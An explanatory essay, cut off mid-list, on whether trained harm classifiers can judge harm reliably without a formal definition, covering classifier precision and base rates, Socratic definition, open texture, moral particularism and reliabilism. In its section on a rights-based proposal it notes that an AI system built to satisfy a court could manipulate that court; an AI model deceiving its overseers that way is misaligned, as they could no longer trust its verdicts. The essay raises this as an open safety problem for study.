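# Whether AI systems can judge harm reliably without a formal definition of it

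## The question and the terms it needs

AI companies screen for harm with trained models that read a request, a reply or a planned action and return a verdict of harmful or harmless, sometimes with a probability. These models usually work without a formal definition of harm, meaning a set of necessary and sufficient conditions precise enough for a machine to apply without further judgement. They rely instead on many examples labelled by people, a policy written in ordinary language, or both. People similarly recognise many cases of harm but would struggle to define it. AI safety researchers have not settled whether verdicts reached this way can be reliable, or what would justify trusting them.

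Medicine has some of the clearest cases that are hard to settle with a rule. *Prehospital damage-control amputation and packed red blood cell transfusion* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a healthy man of 30 whose legs were crushed by an industrial roller machine in a remote mountain area. Neither leg could be saved, tourniquets could not control the bleeding, and the hospital was an hour away by road. With his consent, a trauma team amputated both legs at mid-thigh at the scene, in about 20 minutes. He survived, and three months later he could stand on temporary prostheses but not walk unaided. Amputating a man's legs plainly injures him, but here it was the right thing to do for him.

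Someone writing a rule that amputation is harmful might add an exception for when it saves a life. Weinstein, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *A T2 Translational Science Modified Delphi Study*, asked more than 70 experts to rate 44 draft statements on treating trapped and mangled limbs where resources are scarce. The experts strongly agreed that amputation is right when the patient will otherwise die imminently, giving that statement a mean rating of 6.6 out of 7. But after three rounds, 21 of the 44 statements had still not reached consensus, including one on whether the state of the soft tissue should decide the matter and one on whether to leave published severity scores out of the decision. Consensus required a standard deviation of 1 or less, a strict threshold that several statements only just missed. Still, people can agree that a particular patient needs an amputation without agreeing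 on the criteria for identifying such patients.

Chemotherapy is hard to reduce to a rule for a different reason. The same treatment is right for one patient and wrong for another who looks much like her. Doctors treating a common type of breast cancer use a 21-gene score to estimate the risk that the cancer will return. *21-Gene assay as predictor of chemotherapy benefit in HER2-negative breast cancer* reports that 88% of women with high scores were free of distant recurrence after ten years when chemotherapy was added to the hormone drug tamoxifen, compared with 62% on tamoxifen alone. At lower scores there was no evidence of benefit to weigh against the toxic effects. These results suggest a numerical cutoff, but later trials found some benefit for women of 50 or younger even below it, as Freeman, Saha and colleagues (2025) recount in *Adjuvant Chemotherapy Use for Hormone Receptor–Positive,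 ERBB2-Negative Breast Cancer After RxPONDER Trial*. In one such group, younger women with middling scores and cancer in the lymph nodes, 46% had received chemotherapy.

### Recognising, explaining, defining

The surgeon at the roller machine could recognise that the legs had to come off, and could cite the bleeding, the useless tourniquets and the long road as reasons. Stating a definition is a further ability, because a definition has to classify every amputation correctly, including ones nobody has met yet, and reasons for one case can't do that. *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, relies on this difference. It says that many people with little interest in moral theory are wise and skilful in real ethical situations, and that Anthropic cares most about this practical skill.

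The reasons given for a verdict can also differ from the process that produced it. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a paper on training safety classifiers, gives a "teacher" model the label that expert annotators chose. The instructions printed in the paper require the teacher to argue for that label and not to mention in its final reasoning that it knew the label. The resulting argument may be good, and useful for training, but it is not how anyone reached the verdict. A model's fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of where its answer came from.

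*Good intentions, unintended consequences* (Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues, 2025), a study of forecasting, uses "unjustly or wrongly setting back an interest" of a person or group as its working definition of harm. A human reader can work with this definition, but a machine can't apply it until somebody settles what counts as wrong, which Rostami-Tabar and colleagues leave to future research. They also point out that this problem is hard to escape because harm is connected to rights, consent, responsibility and other disputed notions, so a definition tends to assume what it was meant to explain.

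Claims about a judge also differ in strength. The weakest is that the judge is right, for example that it called a request harmful and the request is harmful. Being justified in believing this requires some evidence about the judge, since an untested judge can be right by luck. Trusting a well-tested judge can be reasonable even in the cases where it turns out to be wrong. On one view, reliabilism, a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, so a good track record could be enough. The strongest claim is that the judge is provably right. A proof requires a formal definition to check the verdicts against, and it shows only that they match the definition.

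*What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) contrasts harm with structural engineering, where engineers understand tensile stress and can measure their materials, so the gap between the written specification and the physical truth is small and known. Here, a specification is any written statement of what a system must or must not do, in formal or ordinary language. There is no agreed formal specification of harm, so the practical dispute is mostly about justification.

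### How a model learns to judge harm

A learned judge is a trained model that outputs whether a case is harmful, or how likely it is to be. Traditionally, people first sort thousands of texts into harmful and harmless. The model turns each text into numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, and outputs a probability of harm. Training compares this output with the human label and computes a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. For a text labelled harmful, the penalty is about 1.2 if the model gave a 30% probability of harm, and about 0.1 if it gave 90%. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty and goes through the collection again, often many times. Finally, a threshold such as 50% turns the probabilities into verdicts.

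No step of this process requires a definition of harm. The labellers may well follow a written policy, but OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that, with the company's older classifiers, the model "never actually sees the safety policy". It has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples share and how they differ from the safe ones.

A finished model is a formal definition of "flagged by this model", because its weights and threshold are precise and a computer applies them without any further judgement. Whether the flagged cases are the harmful ones is a separate question, and nobody can settle it by inspecting the weights alone.

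To settle the question, testers compare a judge's verdicts with ground truth, the answers known to be correct. No instrument can measure harm, so a human verdict stands in for the correct answer. In a typical test, from *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), an author read 624 AI responses without seeing the automated labels and marked 366 harmful and 258 safe. The judge, a language model, matched these verdicts 98.6% of the time. This is a strong result, but it measures agreement with one careful reader. If the judge shared a blind spot with that reader, the score would not drop. Even expert readers disagree. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians rating replies about mental health agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

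Newer judges are given a written policy. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take a developer's policy and the content to classify, and they output a conclusion with their reasoning. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model. Such policies can still leave harm partly undefined. The judge in *When Do Model Internals Help?* uses a rubric under which a response is harmful only if it gives usable information that "materially assists" a harmful request. This narrows the judgement, but the model must still decide what counts as material and what makes a request harmful.

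Anthropic's constitution is even looser, deliberately. It lists factors in how much a potential harm should count, such as its probability, severity and reversibility, how many people it would affect and whether they consented, but it gives no formula for combining them. Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's behavior somewhat less predictable and transparent, and harder to evaluate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's own such document, the Model Spec, a "formal framework", but "formal" there can only mean official. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the October 2026 revision says models should grasp what people intend and value rather than follow instructions literally, which is close to the opposite of mechanical rule-following.

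Developers still use labels too. OpenAI trained the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts, and it reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons directly from the policy. This may be because the examples contain information about where the policy's boundaries lie that its writers never put into words.

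### What "95% accurate" leaves open

A judge makes a false negative when it passes a harmful case as harmless, and a false positive when it flags a harmless case as harmful. False negatives are worse for a safety filter, but accuracy counts both errors equally. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 responses, but 13 of its 14 errors were false negatives.

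Separate error rates are better, but they don't tell a user how likely a flagged request is to be harmful. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines the usual pair as conditional probabilities, the chance that the judge passes an input given that it is malicious and the chance that it passes an input given that it is benign. Both are conditional on what the input really is, but the user knows only the verdict. The user therefore needs the judge's precision, the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful, which depends on how common harm is.

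Suppose the judge reviews 10,000 requests, of which 100 (1%) are harmful. It correctly classifies 95% of the harmful requests and 95% of the harmless ones.

- Of the 100 harmful requests, it catches 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 9,900 harmless requests, it passes 9,405 and wrongly flags 495.

It has flagged 590 requests in total, and 95 of them are harmful, so its precision is 95/590, about 16%. Roughly five flags in six are false alarms, from a judge that anyone could truthfully advertise as 95% accurate. The reason is that 5% of a very large harmless group is a bigger number than 95% of a small harmful one. In general, if *b* is the base rate (the share of all cases that are harmful), *s* the share of harmful cases caught and *f* the share of harmless cases flagged, then

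precision = *s*·*b* / (*s*·*b* + *f*·(1 − *b*)).

With *s* and *f* fixed at 95% and 5%, only the base rate changes in this table:

| Base rate | Harmful among 10,000 | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 8% | 800 | 760 | 460 | 62% |
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.05% | 5 | about 5 | about 500 | about 1% |

The top row corresponds to a balanced test set. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real use. The bottom row is closer to the rate for some dangers. For example, OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent.

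In the same example, the judge's "harmless" verdicts are very reliable. Of the 9,410 requests it passed, only 5 are harmful, or about one in 1,900. The single accuracy figure therefore covers both flags that deserve a second look and passes that are nearly always right. A higher accuracy isn't necessarily an improvement either, since a judge that passed every request would be 99% accurate here and catch nothing harmful.

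Measured systems show the same drop in precision. The judge with 98.6% accuracy judged a set in which well over half the responses were harmful. If its error rates stayed the same on a set where 1% were harmful, its precision would be about 30%. In the related task of spotting invented citations, *HALLMARK* (2026) found that the best independent checker reaches only about 16% precision when 2% of entries are fake. Precision also depends on how closely the harmless cases resemble harmful ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector at a 2% attack rate and found a precision of 12% when the harmless cases were ordinary and 4% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks.

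Raising the threshold for flagging harm reduces false alarms but increases misses, and which of two judges performs better can depend on the threshold. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that letting models reason before they answer raised their overall accuracy at detecting unsafe text. But when false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless cases, one safety classifier caught 40% of harmful cases without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

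Some judges output a probability of harm. Such a judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases it rates at 70% turn out to be harmful. In the worked example, a calibrated judge would attach 16% to its flags. A calibrated judge can still be useless. If 1% of requests are harmful, a judge that gives every request a 1% chance of harm is perfectly calibrated but can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

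A judge calibrated on one set of cases may also be miscalibrated on another. Suppose developers tune it on a test set that is half harmful, where its flags are right 95% of the time, and it learns to report 95% confidence. If it then screens traffic with a 1% base rate, it will still report 95%, but only 16% of its flags will be right. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to train or test a judge and those it later meets. The formal set-up in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* excludes shift by drawing all cases from one fixed distribution, as such set-ups commonly do. Shift can also change the error rates. *HALLMARK* describes models with older training data that flagged whatever was unfamiliar, and the false-positive rate of one of them, GPT-5.1, rose from 41% to 76%. The gene score for breast cancer may be a medical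 example, since Freeman and colleagues cite studies in which it seemed to predict outcomes less accurately for Black women.

Different parts of the question need different kinds of evidence. Philosophical and legal argument can show whether sound judgement needs a definition at all, and formal theory can show what a definition would have to cover and whether any could be complete. Surveys of human raters test how stable the ground truth is. Controlled experiments can measure error rates on known cases, while records from deployed systems show how well those systems judge real cases, at least where someone later finds the mistakes.

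## Philosophical and legal arguments: recognising cases without a definition

In several of Plato's early dialogues, Socrates asks what courage, piety or virtue is, rejects the examples he is given, and asks what they all have in common. Many scholars think he relies on a principle called the priority of definition, which holds that nobody can know that something is an F without knowing what F is. If the principle is true, a judge with no definition of harm never knows that anything is harmful, however often its verdicts are right.

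The dialogues give the principle some support. In the *Hippias Major*, Socrates was criticising some parts of speeches and praising others as beautiful when someone asked how he could tell them apart if he couldn't say what the beautiful is. He had no answer and left angry with himself. In the *Meno*, he says he can't know whether virtue is teachable because he doesn't know what virtue is, just as someone with no idea who Meno is couldn't know whether Meno is handsome or rich.

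In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach named this way of thinking the Socratic fallacy. Wolfsdorf, in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, quotes the two propositions that Geach attributed to Socrates. In paraphrase:

- (A) You know that you are correctly calling something T only if you can give a general criterion for being T.
- (B) It is no use trying to arrive at the meaning of T through examples of things that are T.

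Burnyeat's *Examples in epistemology* explains why (B) follows from (A). Someone still looking for a definition has no general criterion, so by (A) they don't know that any of the examples is genuine. But to build a definition from examples, they need to know that at least some of them are. Geach thought (A) was wrong, because people know "heaps of things" without being able to define the terms they use. He thought discussion was futile only when people agreed on neither the examples nor the criterion, since they can use agreed examples to look for a criterion or an agreed criterion to test examples.

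Anyone who trains a classifier on labelled examples assumes that (B) is false. Burnyeat mentions that it might be enough to know that some of the examples are genuine without knowing which, but he sets this possibility aside because that knowledge would itself have to rest on some general principle about examples. Developers are often in a similar position, since they can be fairly sure that most of their labels are right without knowing which ones are wrong. A learning algorithm can tolerate a fair number of scattered mistakes, but it will reproduce a mistake that the labellers make consistently.

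Plato may also have meant something stricter by knowledge than Geach did. Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, argues that Plato's word *episteme* implies being able to explain, so a person without a general account lacks it almost by definition. On this view (A) is harmless and (B) doesn't follow. People can still work towards a definition from examples they believe are genuine, even though they don't yet know that they are in Plato's sense. In the *Meno*, Socrates distinguishes true opinion from knowledge. He says that a man with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will guide travellers as well as a man who knows it, but that true opinions tend to wander off until reasoning ties them down. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates and Theaetetus similarly agree that a jury can reach the right verdict with only a true belief.

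Brickhouse and Smith propose a weaker principle, that a person needs a definition to judge in general but may still know some instances without one. Wolfsdorf rejects this as a reading of Plato. In the *Hippias Major*, Socrates was judging ordinary speeches, and he would have had little reason to be so angry with himself if he had thought he knew the ordinary cases.

Wolfsdorf may well be right about Plato, but how we should regard a judge that is right and can't say why depends on which of these principles is true. Geach's (A) implies that a model that matches expert verdicts on every case but can't define harm still knows nothing about harm. (B) adds that nobody could have taught it with examples, which is hard to believe, since models do learn from examples to match people's verdicts on new cases. On Prior's reading, the model has true opinion at best. That can be good enough to act on,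 just as a true opinion about the road to Larissa is enough to get a traveller there, but it may not stay true when conditions change, which is roughly the problem developers call distribution shift. Brickhouse and Smith's principle would let a judge know that a beating is harmful but would deny it authority over unusual cases.

### Family resemblance and open texture

Socrates assumed that all the examples of a concept have something in common. Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted this for many ordinary concepts. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he asks readers to look at board games, card games, ball games and ring-a-ring-a-roses and see whether they all share any one feature. He finds only overlapping similarities, which he calls family resemblances because some members of a family share a build and others share an eye colour or a way of walking.

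For example, suppose four members of a category have the features ABC, BCD, ACD and ABD. Any two share two features, but no feature belongs to all four. A learner who had seen only the first three might decide that C is essential and then wrongly exclude the fourth.

The four things still fit a rule, "at least three of A, B, C and D". So the lack of a shared feature rules out only the simple kind of necessary and sufficient conditions that Socrates wanted. Wittgenstein thought that treating a list of alternatives as a common feature was playing with words, and as an answer to Socrates it may be. But a trained model can easily represent a three-out-of-four rule by giving each feature a weight, adding up the weights of those present and applying a threshold. This may be part of why such models can handle concepts that people find hard to define.

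Wittgenstein also complained that Socrates wouldn't accept a list of cases even as a preliminary answer. Burnyeat notes that on a more radical interpretation, Wittgenstein meant that a list is the only kind of answer there can be. This stronger claim is very hard to prove, because centuries of failure to define knowledge, or harm, may suggest that no definition exists but can't establish it.

Friedrich Waismann argued in "Verifiability" (1945) that even a good definition can fail to settle unforeseen cases. Suppose that an animal looks and behaves like a cat and then grows to a gigantic size. People wouldn't know whether to go on calling it a cat, because nothing in their use of the word had prepared them for this. Waismann called this possibility open texture. It differs from ordinary vagueness because people meet borderline heaps all the time, whereas "cat" causes no trouble until something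 very strange happens. They can then refine the definition to cover the giant cat, but they can't foresee every other gap. Harm has gaps of this sort too, since nobody in 1945 had to decide, for example, whether a chatbot that imitates a dead man harms him.

### How courts extend a term

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought open texture into law using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly keeps out a family car, but bicycles, roller skates and a child's electric toy car are harder cases. Hart distinguished a core of settled meaning from a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Even careful drafting leaves a penumbra, he argued, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. When the toy car appears, somebody has to choose between quiet in the park and the pleasure of children,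 a choice nobody had made before.

Hart's critics disputed both parts of this account. Lon Fuller asked about a working military truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the rule should exclude it, so even the core seems to depend on what the rule is for. Ronald Dworkin argued that legal principles usually favour one answer even in hard cases. The disagreement matters for testing a learned judge. If Hart is right, some cases have no correct verdict to match until somebody with authority decides them. Dworkin's view implies that a correct verdict usually exists already, though people have to work it out by argument and may get it wrong.

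English courts have long extended the word "harm" case by case. An Act of 1861 made assault causing "actual bodily harm" a crime but left the phrase undefined. In the 1990s the Court of Appeal held in *R v Chan-Fook* that the phrase could cover psychiatric injury, though not mere emotions such as fear, distress or panic. The House of Lords, then the highest court, approved this in *R v Ireland* (1997) and upheld the conviction of a man whose repeated silent telephone calls had made three women psychiatrically ill. In *R v Dhaliwal* (2006), the Court of Appeal refused to extend the phrase to psychological harm short of a recognised psychiatric illness. The judges compared each new case with earlier ones and gave reasons for including or excluding it, without ever producing a complete definition of harm.

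Those published reasons let other people check the verdicts. A later court has to follow the earlier reasoning or explain why the new case is different, and a higher court can correct a mistake. Chan-Fook won his appeal because the prosecution had no medical evidence of psychiatric injury. An AI system that has learned to judge harm has no such checks unless its developers build them.

Courts don't always require reasons, however. English juries, for example, convict without giving any. In *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that jurors need not give reasons, so long as other safeguards, such as directions from the judge and precise questions for the jury to answer, allow the accused to understand the verdict. Legal practice therefore relies on some decision-makers who can't or don't explain their decisions, but it lets other people question the result.

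### Can anyone write morality down as rules?

Courts start from a text, but some philosophers argue that nobody could write an adequate one for morality. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell imagined a person trying to reduce a mature moral outlook to a set of rules. Sooner or later, applying the rules mechanically would seem wrong in some case, because the rules had never captured the outlook and not because the person had changed their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) traces this idea back to Aristotle, who held that moral generalisations are true only for the most part and that judging particular cases depends on perception.

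Jonathan Dancy went further than the earlier philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that an act of gratitude always has something in its favour, even when another duty outweighs it. Dancy denies this. According to his holism of reasons, a fact that counts for an action in one case can count against it in another, or not count at all. The fact that a remark would be funny is usually a reason to make it, but at a funeral it may be a reason to keep quiet. Dancy's position is a radical form of moral particularism, the family of views that reject or play down moral principles.

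Holism claims only that any reason *could* work differently in some other case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some reasons might still always work the same way, so holism alone doesn't show that there are no dependable principles. The encyclopedia also distinguishes two roles a principle might play. A standard explains why actions are right or wrong, while a guide helps people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains success in the stock market but is nearly useless as advice, whereas "have a diversified portfolio" is useful advice but doesn't explain success. A guide can be useful even if applying it takes judgement. A company's written policy on harmful content is mostly a guide, so it could work quite well even if McDowell and Dancy are right about standards.

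The best-known argument on the other side concerns learning. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, describe how a moral verdict changes as the facts come in. Someone hears that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong, then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life and judges it right, then learns that many more people died as a result and judges it wrong again. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* counts such exceptions to exceptions as the main motive for particularism, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith draw the opposite lesson, that the verdicts depend on descriptive facts. People learn to use "right" from a finite number of cases and then apply it to new ones, often in agreement with each other. The paper argues that right actions must share a descriptive pattern, because otherwise learners would have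 nothing to pick up and their ability to judge new cases would be unexplained.

Tsu replies in *Shapelessness and predication* that particularism remains a live option and that their arguments don't compel anyone to give up the "shapeless" thesis, which says that no such descriptive pattern exists.

Even if the learning argument succeeds, the pattern may be impossible for anyone to write down. Most philosophers on both sides accept that two actions can't differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way. In principle, then, someone could list every possible action with its full description and moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement that such a list wouldn't count as a principle, because it would be enormously long and full of irrelevant detail, and would explain nothing. A learnable pattern has to be more compact than this list, but it could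 still be far too long for a person to use.

In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Marcello Guarini (2010) calls a standard surveyable if it is short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously. A principle filling 1,000 encyclopedia volumes would not be surveyable, but Guarini calculates that 200 million lines of computer code would take up about that much space, and computers run programs of that size. A trained model's weights could hold a real pattern that is not surveyable. The model could apply it, but nobody could state it or check it by reading.

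### Networks trained on moral cases

Paul Churchland thinks people make moral judgements by fitting each new situation to the closest moral prototype they have learned. In *Rules* (2015), he illustrates the idea with a toy network that recognises emotions in faces. It has 4,096 input cells, 80 cells in a middle layer and five output cells, one for each emotion. Training strengthens some connections between cells and weakens others until a happy face activates the cell for happiness. No part of the network contains a rule about mouths or eyebrows. Churchland thinks people acquire moral prototypes in a similar way.

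Churchland's example is a child who sees a classmate, Johnny, trying to sneak a banana out of the lunch bag next to Michael. The child immediately sees a theft, and that label brings expectations, such as that the banana is Michael's and that there will be a fight. But perhaps Michael stole the banana first and Johnny is taking it back. As more of the story emerges, the expectations fail and the child may switch to a better prototype. Churchland accepts that people often make such mistakes and that some are never corrected.

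This kind of correction depends on seeing what happens next. A safety filter that reads one message and returns a verdict usually receives no information about what followed, so it can keep making the same mistake. This lack of feedback may be a bigger difference between the child and the filter than anything about how they store what they have learned.

Churchland's evidence that morality doesn't depend on rules is mixed. He describes a relative who lost all use of language after a stroke but still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly. She presumably could no longer state a rule, but she'd had a lifetime of moral teaching in words before the stroke. Her case suggests that people can exercise moral skill without language, but it is little evidence about whether they could acquire all of it that way. Explaining the mechanism behind moral judgements also doesn't establish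 which ones are correct. Churchland (1998) had conceded that a theory of the brain would not be a theory of distributive justice and that moral thinkers would still have their own work to do.

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how a person could learn right from wrong without principles. To examine this, Guarini trained networks on cases about two people, Jack and Jill, in which one kills the other or allows the other to die. Each case combines such an act with motives and consequences drawn from a set of 14. The network receives a case one phrase at a time and copies its internal state into a working memory after each phrase, so earlier phrases affect how it processes later ones. The target output is 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one. Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing.

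Some of the cases echo a famous thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which kidnappers connect you to a sick violinist who will die if you unplug yourself. Guarini trained the network to treat allowing someone to die as permissible when it frees the agent from an imposed burden. Killing someone for the same freedom came out as impermissible. He then probed what the network had learned:

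- "Jill kills Jack", with no motive or consequence, came out as impermissible, although the network had never trained on the bare sentence.
- With a meaningless blank in place of the verb and freedom from an imposed burden as the result, the case came out as permissible.

Killing seems to push the verdict towards "impermissible" and freedom from a burden towards "permissible", with killing outweighing freedom from a burden when both are present. Guarini concludes that the network behaves as if it held contributory standards, though nobody had programmed them in. These are principles that a feature counts for or against an action without settling the matter alone. The network's internal representations fit this reading. By one statistical measure of distance, a case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network's output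 was "impermissible". That would be puzzling if the network had learned the combination as an indivisible whole, as a very strong holist might say.

This weakens Dancy's suggestion, because a system can learn without anyone stating principles and still end up with something very like them, but it doesn't refute particularism. The network deals with a very small range of situations, and Guarini had already reduced each case to morally significant phrases. In real life, noticing that somebody has imposed a burden on somebody else is often the hard part. The labels may also have followed a contributory pattern from the start, in which case the network merely recovered it. Guarini's own standards are fairly loose, too. A feature always pushes in the same direction, but other features can change how strongly. He suggests that careful planning makes a bank robber's killings worse, but might make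 killing in a just war less bad by keeping it from getting out of hand.

The experiment also bears on how courts reason. Guarini argues that an analogy in law or ethics doesn't have to be a disguised deduction from an exceptionless rule. The legal scholar Scott Brewer had called people who hold this view "mystics", because they seem unable to say what makes two cases similar. But Guarini's network sorted cases by similarity as a by-product of learning to classify them, without any information about which ones were alike. This answers Brewer's objection, at least in a simple setting, by showing a mechanism that can judge similarity without a rule.

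A different objection is that a trained machine lacks moral sensitivity, however well it scores. One version draws on another of McDowell's arguments. An outsider who doesn't share a community's concerns may be unable to see what its members' uses of a moral word have in common, and so can't predict how they will apply it to new cases. A machine that cares about nothing would be such an outsider. It might match every past verdict and then go badly wrong on an unfamiliar kind of case. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, accepts a related limit, that a network of this kind can't represent reasons to itself or offer them to others, though a further process could draw on what it has learned.

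Part of this objection is out of date, because language models readily give reasons for their verdicts, though those reasons may not be what produced the verdicts. The claim about prediction can be tested, and the results so far count against it. The judge in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, for example, nearly always agreed with a careful human reader. Language models may be able to do this as outsiders because they learn from vast amounts of text by people who have the relevant concerns. High accuracy on familiar kinds of request doesn't establish how well they would do on unfamiliar kinds, where McDowell's argument implies they would have trouble. Accuracy also can't show that a model cares about anybody, but if the model keeps predicting well, its lack of concern is not by itself a reason to distrust its verdicts.

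### Learning from case law

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) combine the legal approach with machine learning. They propose that all AI systems should respect negative human rights. These rights, such as the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured, protect people from interference. The proposal leaves out positive rights, which entitle people to receive something, such as education.

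Charters state human rights very abstractly, so Bajgar and Horenovsky let a court or similar body decide what those rights mean in practice. They count a behaviour as consistent with human rights if that body would judge it so. The body would ask which rights are relevant, whether the conduct interferes with them, and whether the interference is justified on legally permissible grounds. Developers can then use its verdicts as ground truth instead of searching for a definition, and predicting those verdicts becomes an ordinary machine learning task.

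The AI system would take a description of its plan and the circumstances, and estimate a penalty that reflects the probability and severity of a violation. It would drop plans whose penalty exceeded some threshold and, when unsure, ask for help or prefer options that people have already approved. It would train partly on case law. The European Court of Human Rights alone has issued more than 60,000 judgements, and criminal cases from many countries cover the most basic protections. It would also learn from statutes, legal commentary, direct human feedback and observation of what people avoid doing.

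If the penalty is too small, a system could still gain by violating a right. Bajgar and Horenovsky set the penalty at −*R*/*p*, where *R* is the greatest reward the system can get from its main task, and they describe *p* as the minimum probability with which it should respect the right. The formula seems to work only if *p* is instead the highest acceptable probability of a violation. With *p* = 0.001, the penalty is a thousand times the greatest possible reward, so any plan with more than a 0.1% chance of a violation has an expected penalty larger than any reward it could bring. With *p* = 0.999, the penalty would barely exceed the greatest possible reward, and a plan with a 90% chance of violating someone's rights could still have an expected reward larger than its expected penalty.

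Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that their proposal offers a framing rather than a concrete technical solution, that it covers only what AI systems must not do, and that parts of it assume future systems will be good at predicting the effects of their actions. They also say that case law is not enough by itself. Past decisions reflect the biases of their time, they may be too few or too inconsistent, and the defendants have mostly been people, governments and companies, who may not violate rights in the ways an AI system would. A court's statement of the facts also often favours the outcome it is about to reach. Critics of an early program for predicting human rights judgements objected that it used documents released together with the decisions, so it wasn't really predicting them.

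A more serious problem is that a system built to satisfy a court has an incentive to manipulate the court. Bajgar and Horenovsky call this one of the main open challenges. They suggest letting later, better-equipped panels revise earlier judgements, so that a deception might still be discovered and count against the system. Even with honest systems, defining compliance by the court's verdict is a problem because courts make mistakes about harm, and a model that predicted their verdicts perfectly would repeat those mistakes.

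Case law is also an unrepresentative sample of human conduct. People seldom go to court over something plainly harmless, so the records contain many disputed cases and few of the ordinary ones that would make up most of an AI system's decisions. A model trained mainly on these records could badly misestimate how common violations are. Bajgar and Horenovsky expect private companies to supply much of the missing training data, much as lawyers now advise clients on matters that never reach a judge. The companies' labels would only be predictions of how a court would rule.

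## Epistemology: what could justify trusting an opaque judge

People can recognise harm without defining it, so perhaps a model can too, but that possibility doesn't justify believing any particular model's verdicts. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justification, disagree about what would justify believing them. Some think it is enough for the source to be usually right. Others think the person relying on the source also needs reasons to trust it.

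Alvin Goldman took the more permissive view in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), which a number of epistemologists regard as a turning point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*. Under his theory, process reliabilism, whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable the process that produced it is. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, repeat Goldman's comparison with espresso machines. A bad machine can make one good cup by luck, but if a good cup came from a reliable machine and you still have the machine, the next cup will probably be good too. You don't have to understand the machine, and in the basic version of the theory, you don't even have to know that it is reliable.

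Internalists object to this last point. Suppose the operator of a harm filter believes its verdicts without having seen any test results for it. If the filter happens to be very accurate, the operator's beliefs are justified by Goldman's standard. An internalist would say they aren't, because the operator has no access to anything that supports them and would have believed a useless filter just as readily.

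Ernest Sosa accommodated both views by distinguishing two grades of knowledge. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) applies this distinction to machines. Someone has animal knowledge when their belief is true because of their skill, as when an archer hits the target through good aim rather than a lucky gust of wind. Reflective knowledge also requires understanding how the belief came about. A fighter pilot with years of training may know how to evade detection without being able to explain how. An AI judge that is accurate because of what it learned in training would have something like the pilot's skill.

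### Computational reliabilism

The demand for reasons is hard to meet with large models, at least if the reasons have to come from inside the model. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to anyone who doesn't know all the steps that matter to its result. A language model's verdict can depend on billions of weights, and nobody could check the whole calculation by hand. Durán and Formanek, writing mainly about computer simulations, thought that people could still be justified in believing the results. Under their view, which they called computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if they believe it because a reliable computer process produced it.

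Durán and Formanek also added a requirement that Goldman's theory lacks. Someone who calls a process reliable has to give reasons for thinking so, though they don't have to follow the computation. These reasons can come from outside the machine. Durán and Formanek list four sources: verification and validation, agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They rate verification and validation as strong because these methods draw on mathematics, and expert knowledge on its own as rather weak.

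Verification checks software against a specification of what it should compute, but harm has no agreed formal specification. Validation checks results against the world, which for harm usually means a set of human verdicts. A judge of harm therefore depends heavily on the source that Durán and Formanek consider weak.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning and says that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". What counts is the algorithm's propensity, its tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases if and when they come up. A filter might have a perfect record over 10,000 homework questions and still be hopeless at judging requests about weapons. A new filter with no record at all might be good at both. The drawback is that nobody can observe a propensity directly. People have to infer it from the record and from other evidence,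 which Durán calls reliability indicators and sorts into three types:

- Technical performance includes accuracy, error rates and how well the algorithm copes with unfamiliar data. For a judge of harm, developers could measure false negatives and false positives separately for each language and topic, and measure them again after every update.
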